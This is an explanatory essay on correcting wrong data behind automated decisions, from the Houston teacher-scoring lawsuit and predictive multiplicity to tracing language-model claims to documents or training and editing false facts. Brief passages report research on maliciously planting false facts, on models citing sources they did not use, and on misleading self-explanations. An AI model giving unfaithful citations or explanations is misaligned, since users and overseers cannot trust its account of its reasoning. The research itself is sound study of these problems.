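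The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas quotes a school district's answer to teachers who asked why it couldn't recalculate their scores. The school district said that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. It would have to pay for the analysis again, and every other teacher's report might change. The judge was troubled that cost should outweigh accuracy, but was more concerned about the system's "house-of-cards fragility". Each score depended on the others, so no teacher could verify her own without the data behind all of them.

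How far one correction moves other people's scores depends on the size of the group. Suppose ten teachers are measured against their own average, and a correction raises one teacher's result by 10 points. The average rises by 1 point, so a colleague who was half a point above it is now half a point below. Among 5,000 teachers, the same correction would raise the average by only 0.002 points. That would matter only to people right at a cutoff. In Houston, for example, a teacher at −2.01 got the lowest of five ratings and one at −1.99 did not. Where the software allows it, an employer could score the corrected teacher against the old average and leave everyone else's result alone, but the Houston district said EVAAS could be rerun only as a whole.

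The court counted a score as accurate if working software had applied SAS's own method to the right data, whether or not the method measured good teaching. Teachers couldn't check accuracy even in this limited sense. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still failed to reproduce the scores, and the district didn't audit them.

The judge let only the claim about unfair procedure go forward. He rejected the others, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. He also left SAS's trade secrets protected, reasoning that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the public agency has to give up the policy. The district settled that October, before trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the union's announcement, which Ravitch (2017) reposted in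 *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. The national union, AFT, says the district also paid $237,000 in legal costs. Because the district abandoned the scores, it never had to work out how to correct them.

When a decision depends on a ranking, correcting one person's score can also displace someone else. Suppose a college admits the ten highest scorers to a course. An applicant comes fourteenth with 62 points on file, but her correct score is 75, which puts her tenth. The person who was admitted in tenth place, with 74 points, should have come eleventh.

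If offers haven't gone out, the college can swap the two applicants. After offers go out, a swap would respect the ranking but punish someone who did nothing wrong and may have given up a job to attend. An eleventh place is fair to both, if the college can add one. A landlord with a single flat can't do this, but might offer the next vacancy or money instead. The college should also process all pending corrections together, since two applicants might each rank tenth if it recomputes their cases separately.

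### Equally good models that disagree

Even if the lender settles the date and the threshold, its choice of model is partly arbitrary. If it had used a different random seed or a slightly different sample of past borrowers, it would have got another model, perhaps just as accurate, that gave different results for some applicants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls this predictive multiplicity and argues that developers should report it as they report a model's error rate.

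Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to estimate the chance of a wrong decision. In the notation of the first section, d(x) is the decision that the person's true features warrant and d̂(x) is the decision of a model drawn at random from the equally good ones. Their theorem is:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

Suppose that four of ten equally good models approve an applicant and six refuse her. Whichever decision she deserves, at least four of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

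The theorem assumes her recorded features are correct, so it applies only after the lender has fixed any input errors. It also assumes the lender's model is effectively a random draw, meaning the lender has no good reason to think it better than the others. To estimate the bound, the lender has to sample the alternatives at random and without regard to her data. Otherwise, it could choose models that agree with its own. Small samples tend to understate the bound. If all possible models split evenly, the true figure would be 50%, but samples of ten would give about 38% on average.

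The 40% is the share of models that approve her loan, not the probability that she deserves it. It doesn't favour approval, since most of the models refuse her. Even when all the models agree, the decision can be wrong, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

Models can disagree about an applicant for two reasons. Their estimates may all lie close to the threshold, say between 0.84 and 0.86, which makes her a borderline case. Or the estimates may range from 0.60 to 0.95, which suggests that the models have learned little about people like her. More training data helps with the second problem. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) repeatedly retrained models on resampled data and measured how widely their estimates for the same person varied. For people with a true risk between 0.8 and 0.9,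 the interval for a two-layer neural network was 0.32 wide with 500 training examples and 0.10 wide with 5,000. Intervals were widest for people at medium risk.

The amount of disagreement between models varies greatly from system to system. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which people leaving prison in Catalonia would return. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people, even though they weighted the facts quite differently. The predictions that differed were mostly for people near the threshold. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used data on COMPAS, the American risk-assessment tool that Glenn Rodríguez challenged, and found some disagreement about roughly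 half of the people.

### Does a second refusal settle the matter?

If the lender reruns the application with the right facts and refuses again, the applicant knows that the error made no difference under the lender's model, but not whether an equally good model would have led to approval. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier researchers who called this a "crisis of justifiability". *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a bank may struggle to explain why it needed the model that led to the refusal.

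The lender can reply that some model has to decide and that using the same one for everybody is at least consistent. If people who complained got the most favourable of ten models' decisions, people who didn't complain would be worse off because they got only one model's decision. The lender can also dispute which models are equally good. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model, which was 77.6% accurate. A lender could fairly object to someone using a 68% accurate model as evidence against its own.

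Singh and Castillo avoid the unfairness to people who don't complain by giving everyone the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with using a single model of the same type, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as future reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The prison system's current tool misses 84.3% of reoffenders. They justify the rule by the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused, which has no obvious equivalent in lending. The rule also becomes more lenient as the institution adds models, because another model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

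Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest using disagreement more cautiously, by sending a case to a human reviewer when the models conflict on it. This seems the better approach for loans. If all ten models refuse the applicant on the correct facts, the applicant has little basis in those facts for contesting the refusal, but a six-to-four split deserves a closer look. A reviewer may be arbitrary too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models carries through to the decisions people make.

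Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the objection that maintaining many models is costly, especially if each has to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability. But the models need not take much computing power. On the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, while the more than two million trees found by an exhaustive search did so for 52%. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that a lender could store a small number of alternatives if it varies both the training data and the model's settings. Checking these models would probably take more work than training them, but models that only flag cases for review arguably need less checking than one that makes decisions.

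### Evidence the model has no field for

A rerun can replace a wrong value, but it can't account for a fact the model has no input for, such as a relative's guarantee of a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues count such a fact as overruling evidence if adding it to the recorded features would change the decision those features warrant. In one of their examples, a student accused of cheating produces drafts and a version history showing that she wrote the essay herself.

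A human reviewer can consider this evidence but has no model for estimating how much it should count, so the applicant has to argue that the guarantee raises her chance of repaying by enough to pass the threshold. Her argument deserves most weight when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about her, for example when equally good models give widely different estimates. The reviewer should see the corrected rerun first, because a guarantee that would lift her from 0.83 to 0.90 might not be enough if her estimate were still 0.78.

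Freiesleben and colleagues support considering extra evidence with a theorem that, with the best possible models, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true if the threshold is 0.5, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on file and 90 of them would repay. With a threshold of 0.85, the lender approves them all, and ten of those decisions are wrong. The lender then learns which 50 have guarantors. Of those, 49 would repay, compared with 41 of the other 50. The second group's probability of repaying is 0.82, so the lender refuses them, and 42 of the 100 decisions are now wrong.

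The extra evidence still helps the lender by its own standards. A threshold of 0.85 implies that the lender considers a default about 5.7 times as bad as turning away a good borrower. If turning away a good borrower counts as 1, the lender's mistakes add up to 57 before it learns about the guarantors and 47 afterwards. But the example shows that more evidence can hurt applicants as a group. People who contest a refusal will also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, so the reviewer may need to ask for other evidence.

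### What the lender has to keep

None of these reruns is possible unless the lender saved the right records when it made the original decision.

| Record | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, including its trained weights | Another version may disagree about her for reasons unrelated to the correction |
| Input snapshot, with dates and sources | The lender has to change the wrong value and leave the others as they were |
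| Feature code | This software turns the raw record into model inputs, such as income and debts into a ratio |
| Threshold and other decision rules | The same estimate can lead to approval or refusal |
| Comparison data, for rankings and relative scores | Her result depends on other people's |

In the Houston case, the judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. They couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The court found that learning about the laboratory's general methods and questioning its director were not an adequate substitute for retesting. By the same reasoning, a general description of a scoring model can't replace the ability to rerun it, although this constitutional argument applies only to public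 bodies.

Source code alone isn't enough either. Bellovin observes in the lecture slides *Contestability* that a challenger would need at least the training data as well, which may contain other people's private information. The lender can rerun one decision with just the trained model, but it needs the training data to build alternative models for comparison.

If the error is in the feature code, which turns raw records into the model's inputs, the lender should fix that code and keep everything else from the original decision. Equifax had an error of this kind in 2022. A lender that saved only the computed inputs, and not the raw record, can't work out the correct values.

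The input snapshot has to preserve the wrong value along with the right ones, so the lender should store it apart from the live file to keep the error from being copied back into that file. Before correcting anything, the lender can test its records by running the old snapshot through the old model. Scoring models normally give the same output for the same input, unlike language models, whose answers can vary at random, so the applicant's uncorrected snapshot should produce 0.78 again. If it produces 0.80, a record is missing or has changed, and the lender can't yet tell how much of any new result is due to the correction.

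## Did a language model's claim about a person come from a document or from its training?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to summarise loan applications, and one summary includes two false claims: that the applicant earns $4,000 a month and that she went bankrupt in 2019. The income figure comes from an old payslip, which retrieval software placed in the model's prompt. No document in her file mentions a bankruptcy, so the model either drew that claim from its training, perhaps confusing her with someone with the same name, or made it up.

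The source matters because it determines what somebody has to fix. The lender can replace the payslip and run the summary again, but correcting the bankruptcy claim at its source would mean editing the model's weights, which is much harder. Brink, Boer and Ulmer explain in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) that no single parameter encodes a fact, and that a model recalls facts through patterns of activity spread across its network.

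A false claim can also be in both the document and the training text, and then replacing the document may not change the answer. This is unlikely for a private person's income, which rarely appears in training text, but more plausible for a court case or a news story.

### Deleting passages from the prompt

One way to test whether a passage led a model to make a claim is to delete the passage and see whether the model becomes less likely to make the claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built a general method on this idea in *ContextCite*. They call the task of finding the parts of a prompt that led a model to a particular statement context attribution.

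ContextCite deletes a random subset of passages, usually sentences, and calculates the probability p that the model would still produce its original statement. After repeating this with other random subsets, it fits a linear formula that predicts the logit of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), from the passages that were present. It uses the logit because a linear formula can produce values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The formula gives each passage a weight, which is its attribution score. Because only a few passages usually matter, the fit uses LASSO, a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough to score 98 sentences.

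Suppose the applicant's file has three passages: the old payslip, a letter from her bank and a list of her debts. If only the payslip mentions her income, the model might write "$4,000" with probability 0.95 when the payslip is present and 0.05 when it is removed. The logits are 2.94 and −2.94, so the payslip gets a weight of about 5.89 and the other two passages get zero.

Now suppose the bank's letter repeats the $4,000. The list of debts still makes no difference, so the table leaves it out.

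| Payslip | Bank letter | Probability of "$4,000" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Deleted | Present | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Present | Deleted | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one passage at a time would score both at zero, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the $4,000 came from the model's training. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it can detect their combined effect. If every combination counts equally and the LASSO penalty is negligible, each passage gets a weight of 2.94, half what the payslip got on its own. The formula correctly predicts the effect of deleting both, but wrongly predicts that deleting one would make the model less likely to produce the claim.

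Adding a term for the two passages together solves this. The formula −2.94 + 5.89 × payslip + 5.89 × letter − 5.89 × (payslip and letter) reproduces every row of the table, apart from rounding. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such interactions in inputs with about 1,000 parts, when earlier methods could handle about 20. SPEX reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. A later version, ProxySPEX, is about as faithful with a tenth of the model calls, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026).

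### How often documents repeat a fact

The kinds of documents that lenders read often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for about one in five benchmark questions on long documents, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed. This was true for 14 of 26 questions on financial reports.

They then hid facts from four models that had answered correctly. When they hid only the listed location of a repeated fact, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they hid every copy they had found. So for 41–56% of the answers, a test on one location would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. Copies also affected ContextCite, which ranked the listed passage 13th on average when the fact had a copy and about third when it didn't, because the copies shared the credit. These figures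 rest on only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

Even covering every copy doesn't reveal which one the model read. That matters less to an applicant than to a researcher, because the lender has to correct both the payslip and the letter either way. Whether the lender can find all the copies matters more. Yuan and colleagues' software for this found about 55% of the pages with copies. Searching for the figure itself finds more but also returns unrelated passages, since a number such as 4,000 can mean many things in a loan file.

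### Newer methods and facts the model already has

ContextCite has to run the model many times for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs fewer runs because it uses attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. AT2 uses deletions on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. For a new answer, it combines the attention weights the model has already computed, with no further deletions. It performs about as well as methods that make many deletions for every answer.

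Deletion also misses indirect influence, because ContextCite scores a statement given everything the model wrote before it. If the summary first gives the applicant's income as $4,000 and then calculates a debt ratio of 45%, deleting the payslip barely affects the ratio, because the $4,000 is still in the model's own text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes drawing a graph of how each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text, then adding up the influence along its paths.

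The question is harder to answer when the model's weights already hold the fact. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared ContextCite with three other methods. They used a standard test of how well a method's scores predict the ranking of different deletions by their effects. For one model and set of questions, ContextCite scored 0.97 out of 1, AttriBoT 0.88, TracLLM 0.64 and TokenShapley 0.39. But the test favors ContextCite, which trains its formula to predict the effects of deletions.

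Trinh and colleagues therefore trained models further on a set of cybersecurity texts and compared each method's ranking of passages before and after. The overlap between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. A passage that still supported the answer could lose its high score because the model had learned its content. When the researchers used the scores to distinguish passages in the training texts from new ones, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

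A low score can therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model would have made the claim without it. To help tell which, the lender can delete every document and run the model again. If the output still states that the applicant went bankrupt, the model can produce the claim without the documents, so correcting them may not be enough. This doesn't prove that the weights were the source when the documents were present.

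### Citations that support a claim without causing it

Many systems that use retrieval cite a document for each claim, but the claim may not have come from that document. A citation can be corroborative, meaning that the passage supports the claim, without being contributive, meaning that the passage caused the model to make it. For example, a model might recall a politician's year of birth from training, then cite a retrieved biography that happens to agree. If that year is wrong, correcting the biography might not change the model's answer.

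Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one citation in seven is of this kind on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents attached such citations about as often as the model they started from, one of them slightly more often.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages or from training. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from its training. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the classifiable answers came from training. The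 four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of those answers, about as often as they did for answers from the passages.

The experiment resembles a lender correcting a file. If the lender replaces $4,000 with $6,000 in every document and the model still writes $4,000, either the model learned the figure in training or the lender missed a copy. Abbas and colleagues at first missed copies too. They changed the passages but not their titles, so models could still read the original number there, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory.

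Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software could spot answers from memory without changing the documents and asking again. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. They blame the approach itself, because they think a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well but fits their experiment poorly, because they had removed the original number from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 answers from memory appeared in the passage it cited, while 96.5% of the answers drawn from the passages and given a citation did. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checking programs were also weak.

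The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents. Given one answer from memory and one from the documents, they ranked the pair correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 51% for ContextCite on the one model tested. But at most 45% of the answers that the best detector attributed to memory actually came from it. The detector mostly picked up whether the model had learned the number, and models often follow the documents even when they have learned it. In one model, the documents determined 191 of the 220 answers that it could also have given without them.

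### Influence functions

If a claim did come from the weights, the next step is to find the training text behind it. The direct approach would be to remove one text, train the model again and see whether the claim becomes less likely. Doing this for every text would take billions of training runs, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The usual formula, as given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, is:

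I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text, z′ is the claim, and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training text changes with each weight, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates the direction in which the weights would move if the text had been missing from training. Multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) estimates how the loss on the claim would change. A high positive score means the model would assign the claim a lower probability without the text.

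For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts the same income for everyone, the average of five recorded incomes: $3,000, $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 and $12,000. Removing the largest income would lower the average from $6,000 to $4,500, a change of −$1,500. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the largest income is 6,000 − 12,000 = −6,000, so the estimated change is −6,000 / 5, or −$1,200. With thousands of incomes, the estimate would be almost exact.

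The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, but language models usually meet neither condition. Size is another obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion squared entries. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar replaces it with a simpler matrix, built in blocks from the gradients of the training texts and the queries. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices.

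### Can influence functions find the source of a fact?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested all three methods on small models similar to GPT-2, using facts that linked two things, such as Warsaw and Poland. For the facts that a model had learned, they removed from its training text every sentence that named both things, and sentences that named only one if that one was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. If the second model did not learn a fact, the first had presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so a good method should have ranked those sentences highly.

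None of the methods did this reliably. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences from one collection of text named both things, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. This was even though the methods searched only about five million sentences plus the relevant ones. They did better on grammar, finding up to 86% for one construction. In the Wikipedia results for K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things. A similar search on the applicant's bankruptcy might mostly return texts about people with her name that don't contain the false claim.

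The second model also got many facts right despite the removal. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the researchers checked. The second model lacked 261 of those but still gave the right answer for the other 400 or so, perhaps because it had learned them from related facts or could guess the likely answer. In the same way, a model might repeat a false claim about a person even if its developer removed every text that states it.

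Evidence from larger models is also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that an ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding texts that stated the fact. Those texts may not be the ones that influenced the model most, but they may be more useful to someone trying to find where a false story was published.

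### Searching the training text for a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) took the search approach much further by comparing an answer with all the training text of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. For the largest OLMo model it supports, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical search takes about 4.5 seconds.

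The system is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much like a dictionary. For each point in the answer, one lookup finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training text. The system keeps the passages that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation. It links to the original web page where it can, which gives a person somewhere to ask for a correction.

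Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The phrase "filed for bankruptcy in 2019" probably appears in thousands of documents about other people. Even a document that makes the same false claim about the applicant may have influenced the answer less than several others that worded it differently, which the search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same problem in computer code, where renaming variables broke up the matches and the true source often no longer ranked first.

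OLMoTrace works with any model, but whoever runs it needs all the training text, which most developers keep secret. Influence functions also require the model's weights. If the lender's model comes from a company that publishes neither, only that company can use these methods to look for the source of the bankruptcy claim. An outsider can search the web for the same claim but can't tell whether the pages they find were in the training data.

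### When a document contradicts the weights

A correction often creates a conflict, because the new document gives one fact and the model's weights may hold another. Researchers create such conflicts on purpose. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes a design in which they first check what the model answers without added context, for example that Paris is the capital of France. They then add a statement to the prompt that Paris is the capital of Italy. If the model answers "Italy", they attribute the answer to the prompt. They attribute "France" to memory and any other answer to neither.

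Models usually follow a convincing document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. Models are more likely to ignore a passage in which researchers have only swapped one name for another, which can make it look implausible. Abbas and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model also relied on its training instead of the document more often when a date was changed by more. It did so in 4.6% of cases when they moved the date by two to five years and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years.

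Larger models in the same family relied on memory more often, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest instead gave the document's number but added its own and warned that the document seemed wrong. Such a warning would help a lender notice a conflict, but it could also cast doubt on a true correction if the model's weights held the false version.

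Even an unrelated document can affect the answer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which *Three Regimes* also cites, six models dropped a learned answer in over 60% of cases when an irrelevant passage was added. So if the bankruptcy claim disappears once the lender adds more documents to the prompt, it may still be in the weights and reappear when the prompt is shorter.

### Signs of the source inside the model

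Conflict experiments reveal the source only when the document and the weights disagree. Brink and colleagues tried to identify it from the model's internal activity, without needing a conflict. They first tested three models to find which names from Wikipedia each could recall unaided. For names that a model could recall, they removed every mention from the passage it was given, so that it had to rely on memory. For names it couldn't recall, they left the mention in. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it answers, to distinguish the two cases.

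The best probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler version was right 92% to more than 99% of the time on two other sets of questions. It scored 0.77 to 0.81 on conflicts, which it hadn't seen in training, and 0.72 when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The wording of the passages explains part of the success, since classifiers that read only the text scored about 0.66.

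A lender would most want to know the source when the fact is in both the document and the model's weights. For such questions, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the document, which suggests it does more than detect whether the model has learned the fact. These attributions are the hardest to check, because nobody has an independent record of which source the model used.

Other measures use particular parts of the model. *InterpDetect* (2025) combines two scores to detect false statements. The first is how closely the answer matches the passages that the attention heads focused on. The second is how much the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, change the model's prediction of the next word. *LLM Microscope* (2025) also uses the feed-forward score but says it captures the weights' contribution only "loosely".

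All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which providers rarely give their customers. Each model also needs its own probe, and often a new one after retraining. A lender using a commercial model would have to ask the provider to run the test.

### Can the model explain which facts it used?

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a clear standard for a model's explanation of its decision. A faithful explanation mentions a fact added to the prompt if that fact changes the decision, and leaves it out otherwise.

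Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its decisions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a similar person who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the model's explanation of its original answer.

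The researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible. If the predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the result would be 9 / 30, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger.

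Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors got the decision wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was about 6–9% for the study's leading models, which newer ones have since replaced. In the income task, these failures were about 1.4 times as likely when the second person had a different education level, and 1.25 times as likely when the occupation differed. Changes in sex, race or age made little difference. The models seemed to have most trouble explaining how they used the facts that mattered most to the task, which are the ones an applicant would most want to check.

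*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them. It also points out that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so an applicant who asks why a model refused her may get the reasons for a slightly different decision.

Predicting a decision is also different from naming the source of a fact. A model could correctly report that the applicant's income led to the refusal and still be wrong about where it got the figure. If it names the payslip, the lender can check by changing only that figure on the payslip and asking again. If the answer changes, the payslip affected it. If the answer stays the same, the lender still has to look for other copies of the figure and ask the model the same question with no documents.

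## Can a wrong fact about a person be corrected in a language model?

The loan summary in the last section contained two false claims. The lender can fix the $4,000 income, which came from an old payslip, in a few minutes. The 2019 bankruptcy is in none of the applicant's documents. The lender can work around it, but only the developer can change the model's weights, unless the lender runs its own copy of the model.

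The table lists six places where someone can make a correction, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Place | What a correction there fixes | What it leaves | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document and its index | Answers that draw on that document | Other copies, and anything in the weights | Search the index for the old value, then ask again |
| Saved memory | The user's own later conversations | Her old chats, and everyone else's conversations | Start a new chat and ask something that depends on the fact |
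| Instruction in the prompt | Answers to prompts that include it | Answers to all other prompts | Ask about consequences of the fact as well as the fact itself |
| Output filter | What people see in that product | The claim in the weights | Ask indirectly, without the person's name |
| Weights | Answers wherever the edited model runs | Related facts, and other models | Reword the question, and ask about other people too |
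| Training data | Models trained later | Existing models, and claims that no text contained | Ask the new model with no documents in the prompt |

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a false claim has been corrected, because a language model's answers can vary at random. If the claim still appears in 5% of answers, someone has to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

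### Documents, memories and instructions

Replacing the payslip may not be enough. Retrieval software usually searches an index of short passages cut from the documents, and the old passage stays there until somebody updates the index. If the lender adds the new payslip without removing the old passage, the model may receive both incomes in one prompt. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) treats updating an outside store of text as one way of editing a model's knowledge, alongside methods that change the weights or add new ones. The paper is about those harder methods, but the outside store is the right place to correct the income. The bankruptcy has no document to replace, though the lender could add one, such as a search of court records that found no bankruptcy.

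Some chatbots save short notes about a user, such as her job or home town, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. ChatGPT, for example, lets users view and delete these notes. A user can therefore remove a wrong fact without anyone's permission, but this affects only her own chats, not what a lender's system produces about her. The old fact may also remain in earlier chats that the chatbot can search, or in conclusions it has already drawn.

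A lender can correct the bankruptcy error for one task at a time by stating in the prompt that the applicant has never been bankrupt. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), a study of planting false facts in models, reports that changes to the prompt or the weights usually work when the model is asked about the fact itself. Both methods did much worse on questions that combined the new fact with others, especially in smaller models. So a model might accept that the applicant was never bankrupt and still describe her as a risky borrower because of the supposed bankruptcy.

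*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared giving models each new fact as a bare statement with giving it as part of a story. The story worked better with every method tested. A lender correcting the income could therefore explain that the applicant changed jobs in January and that the $4,000 payslip came from her former employer, instead of just stating the new figure.

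### Guesses about the user

A chatbot can also act on guesses about its user that nobody has written down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such guesses inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used language models to write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a set characteristic, such as being an adolescent or having a college degree. They then trained probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right in 94–98% of the synthetic conversations held out from training.

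Other probes can change the guess. Each one supplies a direction v̂, and the software replaces the model's internal activity x̂ with x̂ + Nv̂, where N sets the size of the change. Chen and colleagues did this in ten of the model's layers with N = 8. For each characteristic, they asked 30 questions under opposite settings, such as high and low status, and had GPT-4 match the answers to the settings. GPT-4 was right 93–100% of the time, so changing the guess changes the answers. One change was plainly harmful. The chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

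The TalkTuner dashboard shows the model's four guesses about the user next to the chat, with a confidence percentage for each. If a guess is wrong, the user can pin a different value and get a new answer on the same screen.

Nineteen people tried the system while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about their age, gender and education matched what they reported 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A wrong guess about a person could still accurately reflect what the model had inferred. For example, the dashboard listed one man as female, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

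Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0). Seven worried about privacy, and five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred. Nearly half found biased responses. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an eight-day trip.

One woman got better answers by pinning her gender as male, and she was unhappy that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile". The model had guessed her gender correctly, so there was no input error to correct. She objected to how the model used a true fact, and a tool for correcting facts can expose that problem but can't fix it.

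Most of the participants were students or researchers, and the study covered only one model, which is now old. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the four characteristics are independent, so changing a user's status might also change the guess about her education. A user of a commercial chatbot can't add the controls herself.

### Output filters and Max Schrems's birthday

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company replied that it couldn't correct it. OpenAI could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but that would block all information about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). Schrems founded noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, which complained to the Austrian data protection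 authority on his behalf in April 2024. The complaint also objected that OpenAI hadn't told him what data it held about him or where the data came from. It described him only as a public figure, but he confirmed his identity to Fortune (2024).

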